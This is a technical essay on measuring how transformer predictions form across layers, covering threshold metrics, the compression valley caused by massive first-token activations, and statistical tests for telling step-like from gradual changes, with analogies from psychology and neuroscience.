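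They then varied the cut-offs, one at a time, for GPT-OSS-20B on a set of graduate-level science questions:

- With a divergence cut-off of 0.25, the link with accuracy became flatter and weaker. At 0.5 and 0.75 it was clearly positive.
- Moving the depth cut-off between 0.8 and 0.95 changed the share of deep-thinking tokens but left the slope positive. (They write that a lower depth cut-off narrows the band of late layers. By their own definition it widens it.)

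This is some reassurance about the depth cut-off, at least for one model on one benchmark. The choice of distance matters more. On competition mathematics from AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B gave a correlation of 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.633 with a distance based on the angle between vectors, and −0.698 with the KL divergence. On a second mathematics set, the corresponding figures were 0.895, 0.172 and 0.409. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the numerical instability of the KL divergence. But they also used the same cut-offs for every distance, and 0.5 means a different degree of closeness on a scale that ends at 1 than on one with no upper limit. That mismatch may partly explain the change of sign.

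When they instructed GPT-OSS-120B to reason harder, its accuracy rose but its share of deep-thinking tokens fell, which fits poorly with the idea that this share measures effort. They suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn against comparing the measure across models or settings.

The measure can still be useful. Chen and colleagues used it to rank 48 responses by their first 50 tokens, then took a vote among only the top half. This raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the compute. Such a ranking can work even if the model doesn't settle on any token at a particular layer. The plain-language summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long* makes a stronger claim when it compares the layers to the floors of a building, with the model making up its mind about easy words "on the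 ground floor", which a first crossing of 0.5 cannot establish.

### Phase boundaries from an elbow rule

A border between phases is also a cut-off on the depth axis. Lombardo and colleagues derive their borders from the trained lens itself. Each layer's correction matrix acts most strongly along certain directions of the residual stream. Lombardo and colleagues keep the strongest 5, 10 or 15% of these directions and measure their similarity to the next layer's on a scale from 0 to 1. This similarity rises, levels off and then falls with depth.

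The method smooths the profile with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 2 layers, splits it at the middle layer, and draws a straight line between the ends of each half. The border in each half is the layer where the profile lies farthest from that line. This is a version of Kneedle, a published rule for finding the "elbow" in a curve.

The trouble is that a curve does not need an elbow to have a farthest point. Consider

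s(x) = 1 − |2x − 1|³,

where x runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. This is a smooth hump without a corner anywhere. In the first half, the straight line from (0, 0) to (½, 1) has a slope of 2, and the curve is farthest from it where its own slope is 2, at x = 0.21. The second half mirrors the first. The rule thus divides the hump into phases of 21%, 58% and 21%. Lombardo and colleagues' 20%, 59% and 21% are almost the same, so these proportions are no evidence of a sudden change at the borders.

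The stability of the borders is also weak evidence of abrupt change. The estimates shift by only 1 to 3 layers when the researchers keep more or fewer directions, but a smooth hump that keeps its shape would also give stable borders. Elbow rules can also disagree badly with one another. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) compares several rules for choosing the number of clusters in a dataset. On one dataset, Kneedle gave 10 clusters and another rule gave 23.

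Lombardo and colleagues found that in deeper models the middle phase grows roughly in line with the number of layers, while the outer phases grow slowly or not at all. This is harder to attribute to the rule, because all three phases would keep their proportions if the hump merely stretched with the network. So the ends of the network seem to differ from its middle, whether or not a border separates them.

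The predictions themselves change gradually. After layer 1, the trained lens is about twice as likely to rank the final token among its top five candidates as to rank it first. This ratio falls smoothly across both phase borders, to between 1.2 and 1.5 in the last phase. A prediction that narrows steadily from several candidates to one would produce this pattern.

### Is any metric natural for depth?

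Calling the worked example gradual assumes that the logit gap is the proper measure of progress, but one could object that no metric is. Logits and probabilities are both continuous, yet the same change takes 26 layers when measured in logits and 18 in probabilities. The choice looks even more arbitrary once we vary the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.6, which Chen and colleagues used for two of their models, the probability in the example goes from 10% to 90% in about 11 layers. At 0.1 it takes fewer than two, and as the temperature approaches zero the curve turns into top-1 agreement.

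*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) bases its case for logits on how transformers compute. In activation patching, researchers copy internal activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and see how the output changes. Because every component adds to a running sum, it can easily add 1 to a logit difference, but it cannot easily multiply the difference by 1.5 or add 20 percentage points to a probability. An increase of two logits may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the paper's example, GPT-2 medium completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. A modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability, while a rank-based metric shows little besides a jump around layer 15.

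They warn that discrete metrics can make real contributors look unimportant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or make one contributor look solely responsible because it happened to push the total past the threshold. Both errors occur in the worked example. Deleting any single layer leaves a final gap of 3.75 and the same top token, so no layer seems to matter, though 16 deletions would reduce the gap to zero. Yet layer 17 stands out in the plot of agreement against depth, even though it contributed no more than its neighbours. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers a measure based on logit differences to one that counts flipped predictions.

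I find the argument from addition fairly convincing for locating mechanisms, but it has limits.

The final normalisation rescales the sum, so equal updates do not always change the logits by equal amounts. In a real vocabulary, the strongest competing token may change from layer to layer, so the analyst must choose which gap to plot. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch which damages the model indiscriminately can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but they recommend computing several metrics.

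The choice between two continuous metrics can also change which part of the input seems to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL during factual recall. The ratio measuring how much the subject's last token stood out was 4.33 using probability as the metric and 1.22 using logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

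Probability distorts gradual changes less than top-1 agreement does. For a probability to rise by 50 percentage points in one layer, the logit gap must move by at least 2.2 in that layer, whereas the top token can flip with an arbitrarily small movement. The same limit applies to jumps between training steps. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) fine-tuned models on ten contexts in which the right word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". A score computed from the output probabilities sometimes jumped within one training step. The jumps persisted when the token embeddings stayed fixed, and the paper concludes that the discontinuity lies entirely in the softmax. But the softmax is smooth, and the rest of the model was still changing. Although the softmax can magnify a movement in the logits, a large jump in probability within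 one step requires a large movement in the logits within that step.

One defense of thresholds is that a model's output can itself depend on one. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the top-ranked token, whether it leads by 0.01 logits or by 10. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that "in some sense accuracy is the metric we care about", and consider discrete metrics suitable for confirming that a proposed mechanism performs the task. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports probabilities alongside logits partly because probabilities show where an answer ranks in the vocabulary, which affects greedy generation. Logits, in turn, show which components push an answer down when its probability is already near zero. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) pairs top-1 overlap with the KL divergence because probability can shift a good deal without changing the top token.

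The reply works better for the last layer than for the others, because greedy decoding compares only the final logits and normally nothing picks a top token at layer 17. The exception is early exit, which saves computation by stopping the model partway and outputting its current top token. In the worked example, stopping at layer 15 would output the rival and stopping at layer 17 would output the winner, so the crossing affects the result. For a model that runs to the end and samples its output, a quarter-logit change at layer 17 matters no more or less than the same change at any other layer.

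## How pooling unlike tokens can create an apparent stage

Suppose a 32-layer model processes equal numbers of two kinds of token. The measurement steps from 0 to 1 at layer 8 for one kind and at layer 24 for the other. The averaged curve is 0 up to layer 7, 0.5 from layer 8 to layer 23, and 1 from layer 24 on. Each token changes only once and is never at 0.5, but the plateau in the average suggests three stages, with a half-finished result in the middle.

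If a share π of the tokens belongs to the early class, the averaged curve is

M(ℓ) = π · M_early(ℓ) + (1 − π) · M_late(ℓ).

Between the two transitions, M_early is 1 and M_late is 0, so the height of the plateau is π. In a text with 80% early tokens, the same model would produce a plateau at 0.8.

If every token instead passed through a middle state, rising to 0.5 at layer 8 and to 1 at layer 24, the average would match that of a mixture with equal numbers of the two kinds. But the plateau would stay at 0.5 whatever the proportions of the two kinds, and each kind plotted separately would show both rises, whereas in the mixture each kind shows one rise and no plateau.

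A mixture does not always produce a visible plateau. If transition layers within each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the slope of the average has two peaks only when the class means are more than two standard deviations apart. Here the means are 16 layers apart, so the two rises merge once the standard deviation reaches 8 layers.

Splitting tokens into classes works only if researchers define the classes without using the curves. If they sort tokens by settling layer and then plot top-1 agreement, each group's curve will necessarily reach 1 at that group's settling layer. Sorting by word frequency or part of speech avoids this circularity, but it may still group tokens that settle at different depths.

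### Selecting examples changes the mixture

Researchers often filter examples before averaging, for instance by keeping only the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose the model correctly answers 90% of the early class and 50% of the late class.

| Examples kept | Share from the early class (height of plateau) | Mean transition layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.50 | 16.0 |
| Correct answers only | 0.64 | 13.7 |
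| Wrong answers only | 0.17 | 21.3 |

Within each class of token, correct and wrong answers form at the same layer. Pooling the classes makes correct answers seem to form almost eight layers earlier than wrong ones.

Filtering the examples can also create a sharp rise in accuracy. Suppose the coin-toss lens from earlier picks between a right and a wrong answer, and we keep only the examples it gets right at the last layer. Accuracy is then about 50% at every layer except the last, where it jumps to 100%. Real lenses are better than coin tosses, but some examples still pass the filter by luck, which raises accuracy most at the layer used for filtering.

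Keeping only tokens that settle before a cut-off layer, as Lioubashevski and colleagues did, has a similar effect. If settling layers were spread evenly over 32 layers, a cut-off at 85% of the depth would lower their mean from 16.5 to 14 and their standard deviation from 9.2 layers to 7.8. The averaged curve would also be flat for the last five layers, as if the computation were complete.

### One number for a whole prompt

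Splitting tokens by class requires a separate curve for each token, which a pooled statistic does not provide. The best-known pooled statistic is matrix entropy, which measures how widely a prompt's vectors spread over different directions. It is not the entropy of the next-token prediction.

To calculate it, researchers stack the vectors of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix X. The matrix's energy is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths. A singular value decomposition divides this energy among perpendicular directions, starting with the direction that captures the most. If σ_j² is the energy along direction j, then

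p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k², and H(X) = −Σ_j p_j log₂ p_j.

The anisotropy is p₁, the top direction's share of the energy. If 100 token vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular, each direction holds 1% of the energy and the entropy is 6.64 bits. If all the vectors lie along one line, the anisotropy is 1 and the entropy is 0.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found that this entropy drops in the middle layers of Pythia models and then recovers, a pattern now known as the compression valley. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and largely absent in BERT, which reads text in both directions. They interpreted the valley as an information bottleneck, in which middle layers discard redundant detail and keep what matters.

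Other researchers draw similar conclusions from such curves. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) takes near-zero entropy to mean that token representations have "collapsed into a highly degenerate, low-rank subspace". Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, uses the effective rank, which converts the entropy into an equivalent number of equally strong directions. The effective rank fell and then rose in 14 models given multiple-choice questions, and Eliasof concludes that models first compress the whole prompt and then compare the answers.

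### How one long vector can cause the valley

A single token can produce the same drop. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the valley to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, above all the first. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that

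σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where α is the share of the other vectors' energy that lies along the first token's direction. The proof is short. The top direction captures at least as much energy as any other direction, including that of the first token, which captures all of M and a share α of R. Dividing by the total energy gives

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R).

This minimum anisotropy also sets a maximum for the entropy, which is largest when the remaining energy is spread evenly over the other directions.

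Take a prompt of 100 tokens, where the first vector has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900. Even if the other vectors are all perpendicular to the first,

p₁ ≥ 1,000,000 / 1,009,900 ≈ 0.99.

The entropy is at most 0.14 bits. If all 100 vectors were perpendicular and had length 10 one layer earlier, the entropy has dropped from 6.64 bits because one token's vector grew while the other 99 stayed the same. Without the first row, the entropy would be 6.63 bits at both layers.

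We can also infer almost nothing about the ordinary tokens from the low entropy. Compressing all 99 into one direction, perpendicular to the first token, would lower the pooled entropy by less than 0.07 bits, to 0.08 bits.

The result also depends on prompt length. With 9,999 ordinary tokens instead of 99, the first token would account for only half of the energy.

### The valley in trained models

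Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the early layers, the first token's norm, or length, spiked by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same depth, entropy dropped and attention sinks appeared, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention on average rose to nearly 1. In each model, these changes began at the same layer whatever the prompt, so averaging over prompts hardly blurs the drop in entropy.

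Across models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's norm and in entropy had a mean correlation of −0.9. LLaMA3 8B weakened this average because its first token's norm is already very large at almost every layer, so it changes little. The correlation is less surprising because the entropy is calculated partly from the first token's norm. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound nearly matches the measured entropy, even with α set to zero.

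Their ablation in LLaMA3 8B, which removed the first layer's feed-forward update to the first token, provides causal evidence. The first token's norm then stayed within about twice that of the other tokens. Entropy remained at 0.4–0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. (They give these entropies in bits, but describe their main plots as showing entropy as a fraction of its maximum. The worked example also gives 0.02 on that scale.) If the middle layers compressed ordinary tokens for an independent reason, entropy should still have dropped after the ablation. But the ablation also changed what later layers received, so it can't show how ordinary tokens behave in the intact model.

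The valley depends on the length of the first token's vector relative to the others. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector is long from the start, and the valley appears because the other vectors shrink, although shrinking does not make them more alike.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the onset is so regular. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way whatever text follows. This moves its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies. The residual stream then carries the large values forward until a late block adds nearly opposite ones. In Llama 2 7B, the large values appear at the second of 32 layers and disappear at the 31st. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did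 so elsewhere.

### What the first token does to the others

The first token does change abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge within one layer, and *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they disappear suddenly too. The first token also affects how the other tokens are processed. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to retrieve. In that case, the attention weight can go to the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

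Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how broadly each token distributes its attention. On their scale, this fell from about 0.7 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. Ordinary tokens therefore exchange less information from that depth on, so the computation really does change.

The three-phase Mix-Compress-Refine proposal builds on this evidence. Attention mixes information broadly in roughly the first 20% of layers. From there to about 85% of the depth, massive activations compress the representations and attention sinks limit mixing. In the last layers, token norms become more equal and attention shifts to specific positions, which refines the prediction. Performance on different tasks gives the proposal some support. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's vectors did best at 25–75% of the depth, while next-token prediction improved most sharply near the end.

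But not every change in performance falls on a proposed border. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy under the logit lens was flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply, in the middle of the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not count this rise as a separate phase because massive activations do not change there. Their borders therefore follow the first token even where the model's answers improve at a different depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that embedding quality, or how well a layer's vectors represent meaning, is not highest where entropy is lowest.

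Massive activations and sinks can also occur separately. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. The modified model predicted text slightly better than the standard one. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a modified softmax that removes the sink but leaves the massive activations. By the bound, such a model could still have a deep valley in matrix entropy without any sinks, so a drop in entropy doesn't establish that mixing has stopped.

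### Measurements that remove or reduce the first token's influence

The simplest test of whether ordinary tokens are compressed is to delete the first row of X and recalculate the entropy at every layer of the intact model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report this calculation, and Eliasof does not report the equivalent for effective rank. Other measurements provide partial evidence.

Skean and colleagues calculated entropy at several points within each layer. They found only mild compression in the vectors entering attention and in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. Entropy fell markedly when the model added these outputs to the residual stream. They interpret this as residual connections filtering out noise. A simpler explanation is that the first token can dominate the residual stream without dominating the block's input, because normalisation gives all vectors similar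 lengths before they enter attention.

Eliasof tried a version of the calculation that gives every vector the same length, and effective rank still reached its minimum between the first and last layers in 91% of prompts. This is weaker evidence that ordinary tokens become more alike than it appears, because the procedure subtracts the average vector before equalising the lengths, and the first token contributes to that average. In the worked example, the subtraction adds the same component, of length 10, to every ordinary vector, so the effective rank would fall from 99 to about 19 even if no ordinary token had changed.

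The timing also suggests that the first token produces the minimum. In Qwen2.5-7B, Eliasof places the minimum at about 11% of the depth, or the fourth of 28 layers. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in this model at the fourth and fifth layers. The match is approximate because Eliasof sampled only nine depths.

One of Eliasof's own experiments suggests that ordinary tokens keep distinct information at the bottleneck. It replaced the vectors of one answer option with those of a different answer and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. In two models, the replacement answer became the top choice in about 10% of cases, so the option's vectors must still have carried information that later layers used.

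Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, avoided the first token by taking only the last token's vector from each of 10,000 short text sequences. They then estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them locally. In four of five 32-layer models, it was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak came later. These peaks do not directly contradict a valley in matrix entropy, because Cheng and colleagues measured differences between prompts, while matrix entropy measures differences between tokens within a prompt. Vectors could become more alike within each prompt while differing more from one prompt to another.

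An outlier in pooled data may also be irrelevant to the token under study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1's residual stream, but this outlier did not distort the measurements at the position where the model made the decision being studied.

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) studies the table of starting vectors for the whole vocabulary, where a small group of unusually short vectors inflates the estimated dimension. Removing that group lowered the estimate by up to 90%, while removing control groups of the same size raised it. Researchers could use a similar control for the compression valley by comparing the effect of deleting the first token with that of deleting a random one. In some models they would also have to delete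 punctuation tokens with massive activations, since a single remaining outlier could keep the entropy low.

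## Tests that tell a step from a ramp in single examples

Researchers who have kept every token's curve can look for steps and ramps directly, but nobody can inspect a million curves by eye, and real curves are messier than those of populations A and B. Five tests can reduce the question to a few numbers or plots. Each can give a wrong answer, often in a predictable direction.

### Spread at mid-transition

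The quickest test adds one number per layer to the usual plot, the variance across examples:

V(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ (m_i(ℓ) − M(ℓ))².

If every example is at 0 or 1, then m_i² equals m_i. The mean of the squares is therefore M, and

V = M − M² = M(1 − M).

If all examples follow the same ramp, they have the same value at each layer, so the variance across examples, V, is zero. Each token in population A jumps from 0 to 1 at some layer from 13 to 20, while all tokens in population B rise together gradually over those layers. At layer 16, the mean is 0.5 in both populations, but the variance is 0.25 in A and 0 in B.

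For any metric that lies between 0 and 1, the distance between M(1 − M) and the observed variance has a simple meaning:

M(1 − M) − V = (1/N) Σ m_i(1 − m_i).

A token at 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum on the right, and a token at 0.5 adds the most, 0.25. The shortfall therefore measures how many tokens are partway through their change and how far from either end they are.

It matters which layers one looks at. Here are the variances for A, B and the two mixtures with the same average, in which tokens ramp over two or four layers:

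| Layer | Mean | A: steps | Two-layer ramps | Four-layer ramps | B: shared ramp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.375 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

At layer 16 the short ramps look the same as steps, because half the tokens have just finished their ramps and the other half have not begun. We can tell the two apart only by looking at the neighbouring layers.

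Ramps with more evenly staggered starts give intermediate values. Suppose five equal groups ramp over four layers, starting at layers 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17. At layer 16 their values are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125.

Noise has the same effect. A transformer gives the same curve each time it processes the same prompt, so noise here means differences between tokens that are unrelated to the transition, such as lens errors. If every token in B has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.35, the variance at layer 16 is about 0.12, nearly the same as for the staggered ramps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is 0.25 and no longer distinguishes B from A.

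The variance at layer 20 helps distinguish staggered ramps from noise. The ramps have all finished by then, so their variance drops to zero, while the variance from noise remains. One can also subtract the variance observed before the rise began, but this works only if the noise is equally strong at every layer. Lens errors don't meet this condition because they vanish at the final layer. A histogram of the tokens' values at layer 16 is safer than any single number. Steps produce two clusters, staggered ramps produce a broad spread, and a noisy shared ramp produces a single hump around 0.5.

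Top-1 agreement is useless for this test. Its values are always 0 or 1, so its variance is always M(1 − M), where M is the mean, however slowly the underlying probabilities change.

### Threshold sweep

One test counts the layers between the first layer at which a token's curve reaches 0.25 and the first at which it reaches 0.75. In A this gap is zero for every token. In B it is four layers, because every token reaches 0.25 at layer 14 and 0.75 at layer 18. The gap is one layer for two-layer ramps and two layers for four-layer ramps.

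Differences in timing between tokens cannot affect this distance, because it comes from one token's curve at a time. It has to be measured before averaging, because the averaged curves of A and B both cross 0.25 at layer 14 and 0.75 at layer 18, and so give the same distance.

Neuroscientists have used a threshold sweep when statistical fits gave no clear answer. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* examines signals from dopamine neurons in animals that chose when to lick for a reward. The fits classed about half of the trials as ramps and half as steps. A step should cross low and high thresholds at the same moment, so the relation between crossing time and lick time should change with the threshold only if the signal ramps. The sweep was one of three lines of evidence that led the researchers to favour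 slow ramps.

Two thresholds cannot distinguish a ramp from a staircase. A token that steps to 0.5 at layer 8 and to 1 at layer 24 crosses 0.25 and 0.75 sixteen layers apart, as would a token on a long ramp. Adding more thresholds solves this, because the staircase token crosses every level up to 0.5 at layer 8 and every higher level at layer 24, while the ramp token's crossings are spread over many layers.

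Noise makes steps look like ramps. If a token steps at layer 16 and each layer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, any layer before the step has about an 11% chance of exceeding 0.25 through noise alone. The chance that at least one of the 15 earlier layers does so is 81%, so the first crossing of 0.25 usually comes too early. An alternative is to measure the distance from the last layer below 0.25 to the first layer above 0.75. This distance is one layer for a clean step and six for B, but noise tends to shorten it in a ramp. The two measures err in opposite directions, so a result that holds under both is fairly safe.

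The result still depends on the scale, as it does with any threshold. In the earlier example, the logit gap grows from −4 to 4 in equal amounts over 32 layers. The probability of the winner crosses 0.25 at layer 12 and 0.75 at layer 21, nine layers apart. The logit gap, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, crosses the same levels at layers 8 and 24, which are 16 layers apart. Both measurements indicate a ramp, but it is almost twice as long when measured by the logit gap.

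### Averages aligned on the event

Hayes proposed another approach in 1953, the backward learning curve. He considered ordinary group curves "quite irrelevant to basic problems of learning theory", but he wanted to keep the advantage of pooling many learners. As Smith and Ell describe the procedure, the analyst chooses a criterion of mastery, calls the block where each learner meets it block 0, and then averages over learners at block −1, block −2 and so on. Smith and Ell tried this on their simulated learners, with a criterion of 83% correct at the start of a long successful run. The backward curve showed the sudden jump that every simulated learner had made, whereas the ordinary group curve from the same data had been gradual.

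For layers, the event-aligned average is

E(k) = (1/N) Σ m_i(τ_i + k),

where k counts layers from each token's own transition. In A, E is 0 at k = −1 and 1 at k = 0. In B all tokens have the same τ, so the alignment changes nothing and the rise still takes eight layers. Far from the event, the average covers fewer tokens. One whose transition falls at layer 3 has no value for k = −5, and a bend in E at that distance may only mean that the early tokens have dropped out.

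A more serious problem is that alignment can create a step where there is none. Suppose that at each of 32 layers, a token's curve changes by an independent random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This crudely imitates the residual stream, which is also a running sum. If we align every curve on its largest upward change, the average curve will show a step there, even though no layer is special for any token.

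The largest of 32 such amounts averages 2.07. Since all 32 average zero, the other 31 average −0.07. The aligned curve therefore slopes down slightly, jumps by 2.07 within a single layer, and slopes down slightly again. Adding more tokens reduces the noise around this false step but does not remove it.

Aligning on the settling layer has a similar effect. Suppose the logit gap between the final winner and one rival is independent noise around zero at every layer, with a standard deviation of 1. By definition, the gap is positive from the settling layer on, where it averages 0.8, and negative in the layer just before, where it averages −0.8. In earlier layers it averages zero. A plot of this noise would seem to show a prediction that wavers and then locks in.

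One remedy is to align examples on one measurement and inspect another. *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments* applies a version of this to people learning to sort items into categories, lining up each participant's last five learning blocks and checking whether confidence followed the same trend as accuracy. For transformer layers, the second measurement must not share the errors of the first. Entropy and the probability of the final token come from the same lens output, so an accidental jump in one will often appear in the other. The response to an intervention would be a better second measurement.

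Another remedy is to run the same procedure on shuffled curves, with the order of the layers scrambled separately for each token. The real and shuffled results differ at layers further from k = 0. Both jump at k = 0, because even a scrambled row of zeros and ones contains a change from 0 to 1. But the average of the real curves of A is 0 at every layer before the event and 1 at every layer after it, while the average of the scrambled curves returns to about a half on both sides.

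Scrambling does not detect the false step produced by a running sum, because a running sum also stays at its new level. To detect it, one can compare each token with simulated random sums whose changes have the same mean and standard deviation as the token's own. A token that goes from 0 to 1 in one layer of 32 has a largest change of 1, while the largest change in its simulated sums averages 0.39. For a token of B, the largest change is 0.125 and the simulated average is 0.14, so its largest change is no bigger than chance would produce.

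An untrained network with the same architecture provides a further check. Lioubashevski and colleagues found settling events in such a network, so aligned jumps should appear there too, but the jumps in a trained network should be clearly larger. The comparison is rough because the updates in a network with random weights may differ in size and pattern from those in a trained one.

What happens before a jump can be more informative than the jump itself. *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* (Suppes and Ginsberg, 1963) shows this for children learning concepts. If a child knows nothing until the moment of learning, the chance of a correct answer must stay constant until then, so the answers before the last error should show no improvement. The logit gap in the earlier example fails the equivalent requirement, because it climbs steadily before the top token flips. But a flat gap would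 not have proved a step, because the pure-noise gap is also almost flat before its settling layer.

### Fitting a curve to each example

Instead of looking for a particular feature, one can fit several whole curves to each example and see which comes closest. The obvious candidates are

- a step, with level a before layer τ and level b from τ on;
- a ramp, with level a up to one layer, level b from a later layer on, and a straight line between them;
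- a sigmoid with a free slope, a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − τ))).

The sigmoid can fit both gradual and abrupt changes, since it goes from 10% to 90% of its rise in 4.4/β layers. Fitting it estimates the width of the change for each token, which is more useful than a label. The step has three free parameters and the other two have four, so the comparison should penalise the extra parameter.

The number of layers limits what any fit can recover. For example, two sigmoids can both be centred midway between the same two layers, with one taking a full layer for the middle 80% of its rise and the other a tenth of a layer. They differ by 0.1 at the two nearest layers and by almost nothing elsewhere. If the noise is larger than that, a fit cannot set an upper limit on β. It can then show that a change took about a layer or less, but not how much less.

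Short ramps are hard to identify for the same reason. A step from 0 to 1 differs from B's ramp at seven layers but from a two-layer ramp at only one, by half the scale, so one bad reading can change the classification. Measuring the residual stream after each attention block as well as after each feed-forward block doubles the number of readings. Comparing models of different depth also helps, because one layer is 8% of a 12-layer network but only 2% of a 48-layer one.

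Psychologists face similar limits with short learning records. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, smooth curves often fit apparent steps as well as or better than steps do, and only a very large number of observations can distinguish the two. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* reports fitting sigmoids with a free slope to people's memory for individual picture pairs, with a median of 15 trials per pair. People reached the learning criterion after 2.9 trials on average, which leaves only two or three answers before the change. The fits were used to locate the trial of learning, which requires much less data than estimating the slope. Psychologists can run more trials in a later experiment, but a given transformer has a fixed number of layers.

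Two different mechanisms can also fit the same data equally well. Harris studied rats learning to approach a food tray and fitted a curve to each animal's response rate. In many rats, responding began only after a delay and then increased fairly gradually. The Weibull, a flexible function, described this pattern well, but so did a model in which learning was gradual from the first trial and the rat responded only once learning passed a threshold. Telling the two apart would require measuring the underlying quantity that the threshold applies to, not just fitting the curves better. For a transformer, that means using a continuous metric.

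Most fitting procedures also assume that errors at different layers are independent, but errors in a running sum are correlated because a chance deviation at layer 10 carries over to layer 11. Ignoring this correlation makes the best-fitting model look better supported than it is. It also leaves out a plausible alternative to the single step and the straight ramp, which is a random walk with an upward drift.

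### The dispute over neurons in area LIP

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements, steps or ramps during a single decision. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, judges which of two ways they drift, and answers by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over trials, the firing rate of many LIP neurons climbs gradually before a choice of one target and declines before a choice of the other. Stronger motion makes the slope steeper. Neuroscientists widely took this as a sign that the neurons gradually accumulate evidence, but single jumps at different times on different trials would produce the same average.

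*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) tested the two explanations on 40 neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate on each trial follows a random walk with a steady drift, and stays at an upper bound if it reaches it. In the stepping model, the rate begins at an undecided level and jumps at most once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. The firing rate can't be observed directly because neurons spike irregularly, so the researchers fitted both models to the spike times.

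The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did, on a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The difference was large enough to count as strong support for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The stepping model also explained 40% of the changes in spike-count variance, while the ramping model predicted them worse than a constant would have. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials on the inferred steps, the average was flat on both sides of a sharp jump. They acknowledged that this plot could not by itself rule out ramps.

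Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* that the comparison was unfair because steps could occur at any time, while every ramp had to begin at a fixed time. The monkey watched the dots for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but the researchers estimated that it used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of that to decide. A short ramp that began at a random moment would then fit the stepping model better than a ramping model with a fixed start time.

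They also cited experiments with different designs. When monkeys could answer as soon as they were ready, firing rates did not stay at a neutral level until the end of slow trials. When evidence came as a sequence of shapes, firing rates changed by graded amounts after each shape. A single jump per trial does not explain that pattern, whether or not the statistical comparison is sound.

A second problem, easier to demonstrate, was that the ramping model's firing rates could stop at an upper bound but not at a lower one. On trials with strong motion away from a neuron's target, the model's rates therefore fell almost to zero, whereas real neurons often settle at about 10 spikes per second. Every late spike on these trials counted heavily against ramping, although it had no bearing on how the rate had changed during the decision.

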